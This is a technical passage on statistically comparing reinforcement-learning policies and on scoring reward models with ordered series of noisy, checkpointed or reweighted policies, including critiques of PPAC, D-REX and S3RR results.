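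If B is not better, the expected value of the factor in brackets is at most 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that X ever reaches 1/α, and so produces a false declaration, is then at most α. The paper's main theorem is worded as if α limited the chance that a given declaration is false, which is a different probability.

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to five simulated manipulation tasks, with up to 200 rollouts per policy on each task, or 2,000 in total. STEP, an earlier sequential test for success or failure, used 1,280 rollouts. N-SCORE, with scores that gave partial credit for completed subtasks, used 598, which is 70% fewer than the maximum and 53% fewer than STEP. Much of the reduction therefore came from the finer score.

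On a real robot, none of the statistical tests could separate two policies by their success rates at cutting an apple or cleaning up litter, even with 50 trials per policy. When the policies were given partial credit, N-SCORE needed 29 trials to separate them on the apple task and 36 on the litter task. A finer score can therefore separate policies that appear tied, as long as the tester uses it at every noise level.

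Scores can also cluster near the maximum. On a pole-balancing task, the algorithm SAC averaged the maximum return of 1,000 and TD3 averaged 998.6. N-SCORE could not distinguish them in 1,000 trials each.

Sequential tests reduce the number of trials most on easy comparisons, and hard ones still need many. Even with the best constant stake, N-SCORE would need about 1,500 pairs of independent rollouts on average to find B's lead in the two-route task at ε = 0.9. The test also slows down when the scores are scaled to a much wider range than the returns actually cover. If returns can reach 5,000 but noise keeps them all below 50, no scaled difference exceeds 0.01, and even an unbroken run of wins takes about 300 trials to reach the threshold. A narrower range speeds up the test, but it has to be a true bound that the tester sets beforehand.

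Snyder and colleagues warn that running both policies in the same environments could undermine the error guarantee, because the policies' scores may then be correlated. But their proof depends only on the average of r_B − r_A, which correlation doesn't change, so shared draws should be safe in N-SCORE as long as each pair of rollouts is independent of the other pairs.

### Ranking more than two policies

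Six policies form 15 pairs, and each comparison could produce an error. The standard remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error α equally among the pairs and so requires stronger evidence for each one.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) runs N-SCORE on every pair of policies and, once a pair is decided, shares its error budget among the undecided pairs. In an example with three policies and α = 0.3, each of the three pairs starts with a budget of 0.10. Once one pair is decided, the other two have 0.15 each, and the last undecided pair has the full 0.30. The method also prioritises testing the policies whose next rollout is most likely to settle a comparison. Whenever the tester stops, the chance that the ranking contains even one wrong order is at most α. Pairs without enough evidence stay tied.

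AnyRank needed about 50% fewer trials than the Bonferroni method to rank all four robot policies on real-world results. On artificial data, the reduction was 8% with five policies and 37% with ten. In a ranking of seven policies, AnyRank used all the data and still left three tied, with average scores of 0.430, 0.428 and 0.419.

Badithela and colleagues contrast this with Bradley–Terry models, which rank policies by how often each one beats the others. These models always produced a complete order, but the order of some policies changed as more data were added. Counting wins can also favour a policy with a lower average score. In one of the paper's examples, a policy scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The first wins 70% of their comparisons but averages 0.70, against 0.85 for the second.

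A noise test calls for two adjustments to AnyRank:

- Its published results test each direction of a comparison at the full error level, on the grounds that two policies almost never have exactly equal averages. If they do, the chance of a false declaration can double. At ε = 1 all policies are exactly equal, and at a floor they may be, so the tester should halve α.
- The guarantee assumes that all trials come from the same distribution. Each noise level therefore needs its own ranking and its own share of the error budget, such as 0.01 for each of five levels.

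### A procedure for the whole test

1. *Run a pilot sweep.* Try every policy at widely spaced noise levels with perhaps 20 rollouts each. This gives rough curves, variances and correlations. Leave these rollouts out of the final comparison, because they determine its design. They can also tell AnyRank which pairs look easiest, but the benefit may be small: in one test, good advance information reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

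2. *Measure a fully random policy.* Its average return, J_random, shows what a policy earns without any skill. The share of its advantage that a policy keeps at noise level ε is

   (J(π, ε) − J_random) / (J(π, 0) − J_random).

3. *Fix the highest usable level.* One reasonable rule is to stop when no policy keeps more than 10% of its advantage, or when detecting the smallest gap that matters would exceed the budget. In the two-route task, A keeps 20% and B 52% at ε = 0.5, but only 2% and 9% at ε = 0.9, so 0.5 is usable and 0.9 is not. If only one policy has dropped to the random baseline, the level is still usable, since the order is then clear.

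Testers should choose the top noise level before the main run. *SafeExplorer* tested σ = 0.20 but left it out of the results table as a known failure after the return collapsed. The paper reports the figures in its text, but the table shows only the levels up to 0.10. When comparing policies, a tester who picks the top level after the run can also, even unintentionally, pick one that favours a preferred policy.

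4. *Choose the other levels by performance.* Space them so that the average score falls by about the same amount at each step, then add ε = 0 and the low levels.

5. *Share starting states and noise draws* if the pilot showed a positive correlation.

6. *Report an interval for each gap.* Separate intervals for the two policies are a poor substitute, since they can overlap even when the gap is clearly different from zero. With a fixed number of rollouts, allow for the number of comparisons. Four policies at five levels make 30, and a Bonferroni correction for 30 comparisons roughly doubles the rollouts that each one needs.

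7. *Report ties as ties, with their likely cause.* "Equal to within 20 points", "both at the floor" and "undecided after 200 rollouts" call for different next steps, and a bare rank of 3 or 4 would hide which one applies.

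## Scoring reward models with a noise series

A noise series can also be used to grade a reward model. If the copies of a policy are in a known order from best to worst, a good reward model should rank them in that order. The usual alternative is to train a new policy on each candidate reward and measure its performance. That takes a lot of compute, and as Wang and colleagues point out, a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward.

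### The procedure

1. Choose a policy and K noise levels, and run every copy n times from the same starting states. Store the states and actions.
2. Compute each copy's average return under the candidate reward r̂:

   Ĵₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ r̂(sₜ, aₜ),

   where i counts the rollouts of copy k and t the steps within a rollout.
3. Rank the copies by Ĵₖ and compute Spearman's ρ between this ranking and the ranking by noise, with the least noisy copy as the best.

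Suppose a candidate reward gives five copies average returns of 42, 37, 12, 15 and 3, from the least noisy to the noisiest. The third and fourth copies are in the wrong order, so Σd² = 2 and the score is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

The same rollouts can score any number of reward models, so adding another model requires no new simulation. If a reward model takes actions as input, it should receive the executed actions, including the noise, because those actions moved the robot and a true reward such as Walker2D's computes its action penalty from them.

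### Two tasks and five rewards

Wang and colleagues tested this procedure, which they call PPAC-BC, as a baseline for their own score, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). PPAC uses policies generated without noise. PPAC-BC copies a good policy by behavioural cloning (BC) and adds increasing Gaussian noise to the clone.

They used two tasks:

- In *DoorKey*, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The test covered ten random versions of the grid, with five demonstrations and five noisy copies for each.
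- In *HalfCheetah*, a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward. The test used 50 demonstrations from an agent with a return of about 12,000, and 20 noisy copies.

Each task has five rewards of known quality. The first is the ground truth. The second adds *potential-based shaping*, a bonus that shouldn't affect which policy is best. The third adds a small bonus for an unrelated goal, and the fourth adds a large one. That goal is visiting a particular cell in DoorKey and keeping the body at a particular height in HalfCheetah. The last contains no information about the task. It is constant in DoorKey and random in HalfCheetah.

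| Reward | DoorKey, 5 copies | HalfCheetah, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.83 | 0.9353 |
| Ground truth with shaping | 0.91 | 0.9353 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.91 | 0.8346 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.81 | 0.6060 |
| Constant or random | −0.91 | −0.9489 |

A good test would give the first two rewards equal scores and the other three progressively lower scores. The HalfCheetah scores follow this pattern. In DoorKey, the ground truth ranks third, scoring only 0.02 above the heavily corrupted reward.

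Wang and colleagues conclude from the ground truth's low score that the copies did not get steadily worse as noise increased. They attribute this to very noisy policies behaving almost randomly and so not keeping their order. The main paper does not give the noise scales or the copies' true returns at each noise level, so the scores are its only evidence for this explanation.

### How much disorder a high score can hide

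It is possible to calculate what the scores should look like if the explanation is right. Suppose the m noisiest of K copies come out in random order, while the others are in the correct order and ahead of them. A random order of m items has an average Σd² of m(m² − 1)/6, so the expected score is

E[ρ] = 1 − m(m² − 1) / (K(K² − 1)).

For large K this is close to 1 − (m/K)³. Because of the cube, the score barely drops until a large share of the copies is in random order.

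| Share of copies in random order | Expected ρ, K = 5 | Expected ρ, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.785 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.489 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The ground truth's score of 0.935 in HalfCheetah is what we would expect if eight of the 20 copies were in random order. Its score of 0.83 in DoorKey is between what we would expect if two or three of the five copies were in random order. Both results fit the paper's explanation, so the HalfCheetah series may have a serious problem too, even though its score looks high.

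However, other kinds of disorder give similar scores. If the clean clone of HalfCheetah were nine places too low and the other 19 copies were in order, the score would be 0.932. If the return rose again at high noise, so that the six noisiest copies came out exactly reversed, the score would be 0.947. Repeating the test with new rollouts would help to distinguish these cases from a random order, which would change, while a misplaced clone or a real upturn would stay.

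The HalfCheetah scores look like the result of one ranking per reward, or of many identical ones, although the paper describes averaging the correlations over the starting states of the demonstrations. For a single ranking of 20 copies without ties, ρ equals 1 − D/1330, where D is the sum of squared rank differences and is always even. The four different scores in the column match D = 86, 220, 524 and 2,592 to all four decimals. An average over many different rankings would match such a value only about one time in 15, so four matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The scores don't show how much they would vary with a new clone.

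### Why the true reward came third in DoorKey

A gap of 0.08 is small for rankings of five copies, where swapping two neighbours lowers the score by 0.10. If the three noisiest copies are in random order, the score of a single ranking has a standard deviation of 0.14. With one independent ranking for each of the ten grids, the difference between two average scores would have a standard error of about 0.06, so the ground truth could score 0.08 lower by chance. The test may have used several rankings per grid, which would reduce the error, but the paper reports no margins of error.

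Another possible cause is a floor in the ground-truth reward. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains DoorKey, success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) and failure earns 0. All copies that never reach the goal therefore tie at 0. If this happens to the three noisiest copies, the ground-truth reward scores 0.89 when tied copies share a rank, and 0.80 on average when the software breaks ties arbitrarily. A corrupted reward with a bonus for visiting another cell can break these ties. If less noisy copies visit that cell more often, the corrupted reward ranks the failing copies in the expected order and scores higher than the ground-truth reward.

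The shaping could have the same effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one can add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to s′ without changing which policy is optimal. Φ is the *potential*, a number for each state, such as a rough measure of progress. The bonus for reaching a promising state is taken away again on leaving it, so an agent can't profit by going back and forth.

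Over an episode of N steps, almost all of the potentials cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what is left:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The last term is the same for all copies that start in the same state s₀. The middle term depends on where and when an episode ends, so it can change the ranking of the copies. In one of Grześ's examples, an agent can end an episode in a state with reward 100 and potential 10, or in one with reward 0 and potential 1,000. With shaping, it prefers the state with reward 0 whenever γ is above about 0.10.

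Setting the potential to zero in the last state of every episode fixes this. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this includes episodes that end because time runs out. If the DoorKey test left this out, two copies that both failed would no longer tie, because their shaped returns would depend on where each one ended.

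This would also explain why shaping made no difference in HalfCheetah. According to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, episodes last 1,000 steps by default and never end early. With γ = 0.99, γᴺ is then about 0.00004, so the potential at the end has almost no effect.

### Why uninformative rewards score near −1

A reward that contains no information can score far from 0. The constant reward scored −0.91 in DoorKey and the random one scored −0.9489 in HalfCheetah, both further from 0 than the ground truth.

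In DoorKey, episode length is a likely reason. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. If the constant is positive, slow and failing copies collect it for longer and get higher returns, which reverses the ranking. Müller and Kudenko describe this more generally, noting that a positive reward at every step favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

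A constant reward of −1 would therefore score 0.91 instead of −0.91, level with the best rewards in the column, although it contains no more information about keys or doors than a constant of 1. This conflicts with a proposition in Wang and colleagues' paper that adding a constant to a reward leaves the score unchanged. The proposition holds if all episodes last equally long, because every copy then gains the same amount. Episodes in DoorKey differ in length, so subtracting 2 from a reward of 1 per step reverses every comparison.

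The constant reward also gives a hint of how large chance effects are. Without discounting, the true return in DoorKey depends almost entirely on episode length, so a positive constant should rank the copies in nearly the reverse of the true order and score close to −0.83. It actually scores −0.91, and this difference is as large as the one between the ground truth and the two rewards above it.

Every HalfCheetah episode has the same number of steps, so episode length can't explain the result there. If the random reward were a new random number at each step, all copies would have the same expected return. The score of a single ranking would then average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a score of −0.9489 would be practically impossible. A reward that is a random but fixed function of the state and action fits this score much better.

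To see why such a function scores near −1 or 1, take a task that lasts one step. With replacement noise, a copy's return under any reward r̂ is

Ĵ(ε) = (1 − ε) · r̂(policy's action) + ε · (average r̂ of a random action).

This is a straight line in ε, so it either falls throughout, for a score of 1, or rises throughout, for a score of −1. A reward function drawn at random, with no preference for any action, has a 50% chance of scoring 1.

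The 20 copies form 190 pairs, but in the one-step task every pair tests only whether the policy's action earns more than an average random one. Brown and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, k randomly chosen comparisons between rollouts rule out all but about 1/2ᵏ of the wrong reward functions. The 190 comparisons in the noise series leave half of the wrong reward functions, while ten randomly chosen comparisons would leave about one in a thousand.

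In longer tasks the curves can bend, because noise also changes which states the robot visits, so a series can rule out more candidates. But neighbouring copies still behave similarly, and a smooth curve through 20 of them will often rise or fall over most of the series. A tester can measure this problem by scoring perhaps 100 random reward functions, such as untrained neural networks, on the same series. If 30 of them score above 0.9, a score of 0.93 is very weak evidence that a candidate is a good reward model.

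### Two shortcuts to a high score

Some simple rewards rank a noise series correctly because they detect the noise itself. One example is a penalty for jerky movement:

r̂ = −(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)².

Suppose a reward consists only of a penalty equal to the squared difference between successive torques, and a policy always outputs a torque of 0, where torques range from −1 to 1. Under replacement noise, the torque is 0 with probability 1 − ε and uniformly random otherwise, so its variance is ε/3. Successive torques are independent, so the penalty averages 2ε/3 per step, which is 0 without noise, 0.2 at ε = 0.3 and 0.4 at ε = 0.6. With enough rollouts, this reward gets a perfect score on any such noise series, whatever the task. Training on it would produce a robot that holds its torques constant, for instance at zero.

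The same shortcut also works for policies that do something useful. If a policy's own torques change slowly and their mean square is at most 1/3, the value for a uniformly random torque, the penalty still rises with every increase in ε, ignoring the effect of noise on the policy's later outputs. If the policy uses stronger torques, the penalty can start to fall at high noise. A reward model that takes only the states as input may get the same signal from sudden changes in joint speed.

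One way to detect this shortcut is to include the smoothness penalty among the candidates. If it scores as high as the learned reward model, the series gives no evidence that the model has learned anything more. Another is to use noise that changes slowly over time, scaled to keep the true returns about the same. A reward model that relies on jerkiness will probably score lower on the new series.

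The other shortcut is to reward survival, as with the walker that earned 1 point per step for staying upright. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that in training, such repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A reward of 1 per step gives a ρ near 1 for a walker that falls when disturbed and near −1 in DoorKey. In HalfCheetah it gives every copy the same return, so ρ is undefined.

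On Atari games, Brown and colleagues passed D-REX's learned reward through a function that makes it positive at every step, so surviving longer always increased an agent's total reward. To check whether this alone explained their results, they trained agents in the same way but with a reward of 1 per step.

| Game | Best demonstration | Survival reward | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
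| Breakout | 59 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,123 |

D-REX did better than the survival reward on six of the seven games, so its reward contained more than a bonus for staying alive. But the survival reward alone beat the best demonstration on three games. It failed completely on Enduro and Seaquest, because an agent can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing.

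The experiment measured the results of training, not how the survival reward ranks noisy copies. Still, it shows how much the choice between the two rewards can matter when a series doesn't separate them. Choosing the survival reward would have lost about a quarter of the score on Beam Rider and nearly all of it on Seaquest.

### Conditions for comparing two reward models

A higher score is evidence of a better reward model only if five conditions hold. A tester can check each of them.

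*The series is in order under a reward known to be correct.* In a benchmark, the tester can check this by scoring the ground-truth reward itself. If its score is clearly below 1, the tester should rank the copies by their measured true returns and use that ranking as the reference instead of the noise levels. Without a ground truth, an independent measure of success can take its place.

*Neighbouring copies differ clearly in true return.* A confidence interval for each gap can check this, and copies that are too close should be merged or dropped. Gap size also affects how hard the test is for the reward model. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict rewards from camera images and a written goal, using 24 simulated manipulation tasks. They then measured how often the model correctly ordered two moments from the same task, depending on the difference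 in their true rewards. Accuracy was above 80% for differences between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalised scale, and lower for smaller ones.

It also dropped for differences above 0.7, which one would expect to be the easiest. Krack and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. Their expert policies switched to random actions once they had solved a task, so an object might slip out of the gripper. The images just before and just after the slip look nearly the same but have very different rewards, so wide spacing doesn't guarantee an easy comparison.

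The same model ranked the moments within a rollout much less accurately when the actions were random than when they came from an expert, although it had trained on both. The rewards in random rollouts, which make up the noisy end of a series, are all low, so their order depends on small differences. These results are for single moments. Averaging over whole rollouts removes some of the errors, but not those that always go in the same direction. A score therefore depends on the series as well as the model, and two models' scores can be compared only if both ranked the same copies.

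*The difference in scores is larger than the sampling error.* Both models should score the same rollouts, so that a lucky rollout affects both. With ten grids, the tester can draw ten at random with replacement, recompute the difference between the two scores, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the difference often changes sign, the tester can't conclude that either model scores better. HalfCheetah seems to have only one clone, so resampling can't show how much the result depends on that clone. The tester can measure this by training several clones on different demonstrations.

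*Starting states match, and shaping terms cancel at the end of episodes.* Copies that start in different states have different values of Φ(s₀), which can change their order even if the potential at the end is zero. One way to check both parts at once is to add shaping with a made-up potential to any reward, without setting the potential to zero at the end, and score it again. The score should stay the same. If it changes, the test would treat two reward models differently even though they differ only in shaping. Adding a constant to the reward checks for the influence of episode length in the same way. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding c to every reward amounts to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), so both checks test for the same fault.

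The tester should also freeze the reward model before scoring. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the classical guarantee covers a fixed potential. Many reward models, however, keep changing while a policy trains on them. For example, if a model rescales its rewards with a running average, it scores the first and last copies on different scales.

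*The series contains the situations that matter in use.* One can check this by listing the situations the reward model will have to judge and counting how often they occur in the stored rollouts. If its job is to flag faulty runs of the same robot on the same task, a noise series probably covers most of these situations. Accuracy on one task may not carry over to a new one. When Krack and colleagues trained their model on opening a drawer and tested it on closing one, its pairwise accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about chance. This was partly because the true reward for closing is nearly all-or-nothing, while the model's predictions change gradually. The mismatch hurt most in random rollouts. Within expert rollouts, Kendall's τ fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

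### Behaviour better than the original policy

The most common use of a reward model is to train a new policy, and the last condition is the hardest to meet in this use. Training optimises the policy for reward under the model. If it goes well, the new policy is better than the one the tester started with, but a noise series normally contains only that starting policy and worse ones.

Suppose the original walker moves at 2 metres per second, and its noisy copies at 1.6, 1, 0.5 and 0. A reward model gives v(4 − v) for a speed of v, so the five get 4, 3.84, 3, 1.75 and 0, which ranks them perfectly. But a better policy that walks at 3 metres per second gets 3, the same as the copy that walks at 1 metre per second. Training on this reward would never produce a walker faster than 2 metres per second, and adding more noise levels would not reveal the problem.

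Brown and colleagues' theory shows the same gap in a more general form. They prove that a policy trained on a learned reward beats the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return by more than

2e/(1 − γ) + a term for the difference between the trained policy's behaviour and the optimal one.

Here e is the learned reward's largest error in any state. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 200e, so an error of 0.1 requires a shortfall of 20 points when the highest possible return is 100. A noise series can reveal errors only in states that its copies visit, so it cannot bound e.

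They therefore tested D-REX's rewards directly on better behaviour, using rollouts from agents that had trained longer than the demonstrator. On most tasks, the returns predicted by the learned reward correlated fairly strongly with the true returns. This is much better evidence than a high score on the noise series, but the test requires policies that are already better than the original, and developers who had such policies for their own task would have less need of a reward model.

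Even a fairly strong correlation doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. In Pong, the clone that generated the noise series scored 8.6, and D-REX's final agent did far worse. Either the learned reward was inaccurate for good play or training failed for another reason, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Experiments with language models also suggest that ranking tests predict the results of training poorly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured how accurately various reward models ranked outputs, then optimised language models on them and recorded the gain in true reward. The correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even for versions of the accuracy measure that give more weight to harmful mistakes. The paper measured accuracy on outputs from the language models before optimisation, so, like a noise series,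 its accuracy figures don't cover outputs that appear only after optimisation.

Wang and colleagues accept a similar limit for PPAC itself, regarding a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good reward model, because it tests the model only in situations that the demonstrations cover. For a noise series, a high score isn't even necessary unless the copies' true returns follow the expected order. The correct reward scored only 0.83 in DoorKey. A low score is therefore a reason to check the copies' true returns before rejecting the reward model.

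## Building ordered policies without noise

Besides adding noise, a tester can get policies of known rank by training policies badly on purpose, saving one policy at different stages of its training, or moving a poor policy towards a good one in small steps. A tester can also skip the series and compare the reward model with people's rankings or with a known reward. Each method relies on its own assumption instead of the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour.

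### Weakening the learner

S3RR, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, gets worse policies by making training harder. It builds on SSRR, which starts with *adversarial imitation*: one network learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the policy learns to fool it. SSRR trains one policy this way and adds noise to it. S3RR repeats the training several times, each time with a bigger handicap of one of these kinds:

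- fewer demonstrations (10, 6, 3, then 1),
- smaller networks (from five layers down to one),
- sparser networks, using a penalty that pushes weights towards zero (with a coefficient from 0.01 to 100).

The rest is the same as in SSRR, with the size of the handicap in place of the noise level. Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true rewards on two simulated robots, averaged over five trials. They then trained a policy on the reward of each kind that correlated best with the true reward.

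| Source of the series | HalfCheetah, correlation | HalfCheetah, final return | Ant, correlation | Ant, final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller network | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Sparser weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Noise (SSRR, plain imitation) | 0.917 | – | 0.615 | – |
| Noise (SSRR, noise-robust imitation) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

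S3RR uses plain imitation, so the fourth row is the fairest comparison for the series itself. All six S3RR correlations are higher than those in that row. The stronger version of SSRR still does better on Ant, which suggests that a better first reward can matter more than a better series.

The assumption that a bigger handicap gives a worse policy failed on Ant. With the sparsity penalty, the policies did well at coefficients of 1 and 100 but acted randomly at 10. The policy that S3RR labelled the worst was therefore better than the one before it. Each level comes from a separate training run, so one lucky or unlucky run can put the series out of order, and more rollouts won't correct the order.

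The three final Ant policies all scored below the best demonstration, which earned 1,559. Chen and colleagues suspect that lower correlations were the cause, but "fewer demonstrations" had a correlation of 0.941 on Ant and still failed. On HalfCheetah, SSRR's reward had the same average correlation, and its policy more than doubled the best demonstration's return of 1,246. The three Ant returns are within 12 points of each other. By default, Ant gives 1 point per step for keeping the torso at a normal height, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns close to 1,000. All three policies may have learned little more than to stand still.

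S3RR needs a new imitation run for each level, so its series have only four or five levels, compared with 21 for SSRR. With so few levels, a close sigmoid fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape.

### Saving checkpoints during imitation

A single imitation run already produces many policies, most of them worse than the final one. *Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses these policies to train reward models. Its method, APEC, picks two checkpoints from very different stages of adversarial imitation and labels the later one as better.

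Wang and colleagues prove that the pairs APEC selects are in the right order. The proof applies to checkpoints that are far apart in training, so it doesn't imply that every checkpoint beats the one just before it. They describe the underlying theory as a lower bound on the policy's value during training, and a policy can sometimes get worse even as that bound rises. APEC's wide spacing therefore has the same purpose as D-REX's minimum gap of 0.3 between noise levels.

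APEC's main advantage is variety, because half-trained policies make different mistakes from a finished policy with random actions mixed in. On eight continuous control tasks, some with camera images as input, APEC's pairs covered a broader range of behaviour than the comparison methods' pairs. Its reward models also agreed more closely with the true rewards and produced better policies.

### Moving a poor policy towards the expert

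PPAC, the score that Wang and colleagues propose for reward models, builds its series in the opposite direction, from poor to good. It needs pairs of trajectories that start in the same state, one chosen and one rejected. It treats the chosen ones as coming from an expert who is optimal under the unknown true reward.

1. *Estimate the expert's action values.* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and letting the expert continue. An algorithm called SPOIL estimates it from the chosen trajectories. It starts with a uniformly random policy and looks for the function Q that puts the expert's actions furthest above the policy's average action. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high Q and repeats.
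2. *Clone the rejected behaviour.* This gives the first and worst policy, π₁.
3. *Compute a surrogate advantage.* For each action, this is Â(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V̂(s), where V̂(s) is the average of Q over the current policy's actions.
4. *Reweight the actions.* The next policy is

   π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Â(s, a)/α).

A large α means a small step. If two equally likely actions differ by 20 in Q and α = 100, the better one's probability rises from 50% to 55%. In practice, a new network learns the reweighted policy by weighted behavioural cloning on the current policy's rollouts.
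5. *Repeat until the policy stops changing.* Keep K policies about evenly spaced in V̂.
6. *Correlate.* Run each policy from every starting state in the data, rank the policies by their return under the candidate reward, and compute Spearman's ρ with the order in which step 4 produced them. PPAC is the average over starting states.

Although PPAC needs no reinforcement learning, it does need a simulator or a real robot to run the intermediate policies.

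### Does every step improve the policy?

Wang and colleagues state that each exact update raises the policy's true value in every state. The following task, which is not from their paper, is a counterexample. Every state has two actions. The first action either ends the episode with a return of 0 or enters a route. Ten correct actions in a row on the route give a return of 10, and any error ends the episode with a return of −10.

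The expert enters and earns 10. The starting policy is uniformly random, so it enters half the time and almost always fails when it does, which gives it a value of −4.99. In the expert's action values, entering is worth 10 more than leaving, and a correct action on the route is worth 20 more than an error. With α = 100 and no discounting, the updates give the following.

| Updates | Chance of entering | Chance of completing the route | V̂ in the first state | True value |
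|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 5.00 | −4.99 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.3% | 5.25 | −5.22 |
| 4 | 59.9% | 2.4% | 5.99 | −5.69 |
| 8 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 6.90 | −4.71 |
| 14 | 80.2% | 55.4% | 8.02 | 0.87 |

The first four updates each make the policy worse, and it takes eight to get back above the starting value. The updates make the policy more likely to enter the route because entering is a good choice for the expert, but the policy itself still fails on the route nearly every time.

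The performance difference lemma shows where the argument fails. A policy's shortfall from the expert is the sum of the expected losses from its mistakes, measured by the expert's advantages. The first update makes mistakes rarer in every state. The expected loss from leaving at the start falls from 5 to 4.75, but the expected loss from errors on the route rises from 9.99 to 10.47, because the policy reaches the route more often. The lemma that Wang and colleagues use for their update compares values of V̂, which assume that the expert acts from the second action on. V̂ rises throughout the table, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

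The main paper states no condition that would exclude this task, and leaves the proofs to a supplement. The proposition is false as stated. It holds for one-step tasks, where there are no later actions to get wrong. A larger step size can also avoid the dip. With α = 10, the first update raises the value from −4.99 to −3.20.

The effect on a PPAC score may be small. Suppose a tester keeps five policies from this task, evenly spaced in V̂ from 5 to 10. Their true values are −4.99, −5.67, −2.27, 5.55 and 10, so the first two are in the wrong order and the ground-truth reward scores 0.90 instead of 1.

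There is a more basic difficulty with the expert's action values. If Q were exact, the reward would follow from it, because

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the expert's value in the next state. But Wang and colleagues themselves describe recovering the exact reward from demonstrations as an ill-posed problem. For example, demonstrations in which the expert always turns left don't show whether turning right is slightly worse or fatal. They name inaccurate values from limited data as a weakness of PPAC, but even unlimited demonstrations of the same expert would leave this question open. The estimated Q can still be good enough to produce an ordered series, so the order is something to measure, not something the theory provides.

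### Scores for PPAC and for checkpoints

Wang and colleagues scored the same five rewards with both PPAC and the noise series. They also tried PPAC-AIL, a version that replaces the reweighted policies with checkpoints from adversarial imitation, as in APEC.

| Reward | DoorKey, PPAC-AIL | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, PPAC-AIL | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.9774 | 0.9873 |
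| Ground truth with shaping | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.9774 | 0.9873 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.9774 | 0.7549 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.622 | 0.48 | 0.9549 | 0.5203 |
| Constant or random | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.9489 | −0.9293 |

On both tasks, PPAC gives the ground truth and its shaped version the same nearly perfect score and clearly separates the corrupted rewards from them. Its series of policies was evidently close to the correct order on these tasks, whether or not the proof holds, and in DoorKey it did much better than the noise series.

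Some of the improvement may come from the choice of end points. PPAC's series starts with a clone of a medium-skill agent, whereas a noise series can run down to random behaviour, where many copies score about the same. A noise series that stopped at medium skill might also do better, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. Unlike the other two versions, PPAC also used the rejected trajectories.

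In HalfCheetah, PPAC-AIL barely distinguishes the first four rewards. Wang and colleagues attribute this to checkpoints that are too close in value. But checkpoints with nearly equal values should often come out in the wrong order, and the ground truth still scores 0.9774. Large gaps between checkpoints would explain the result better, because a bonus for body height is too small to reorder checkpoints that differ greatly in speed. Large gaps make a series easy to put in order, but they also make it easy for a flawed reward to rank the series correctly.

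It's also unclear how low the corrupted rewards should score. The experiment ranks the five rewards by how they were built and does not report how well policies trained on them perform. If adding a small bonus to the reward hardly affects training, PPAC-AIL's 0.9774 is a fairer score for that reward than PPAC's 0.7549.

### Asking people for the order

Instead of assuming an order, a tester can ask someone who knows the task. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, or TAC, as Kendall's τ_b between a person's ranking of trajectories and the ranking by a reward function:

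TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs of policies that have the same order under the reward and in the person's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

One of their examples is a reward for a self-driving car that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. If we rank a safe trip, the risky car, the parked car and a certain crash, the reward and these people agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

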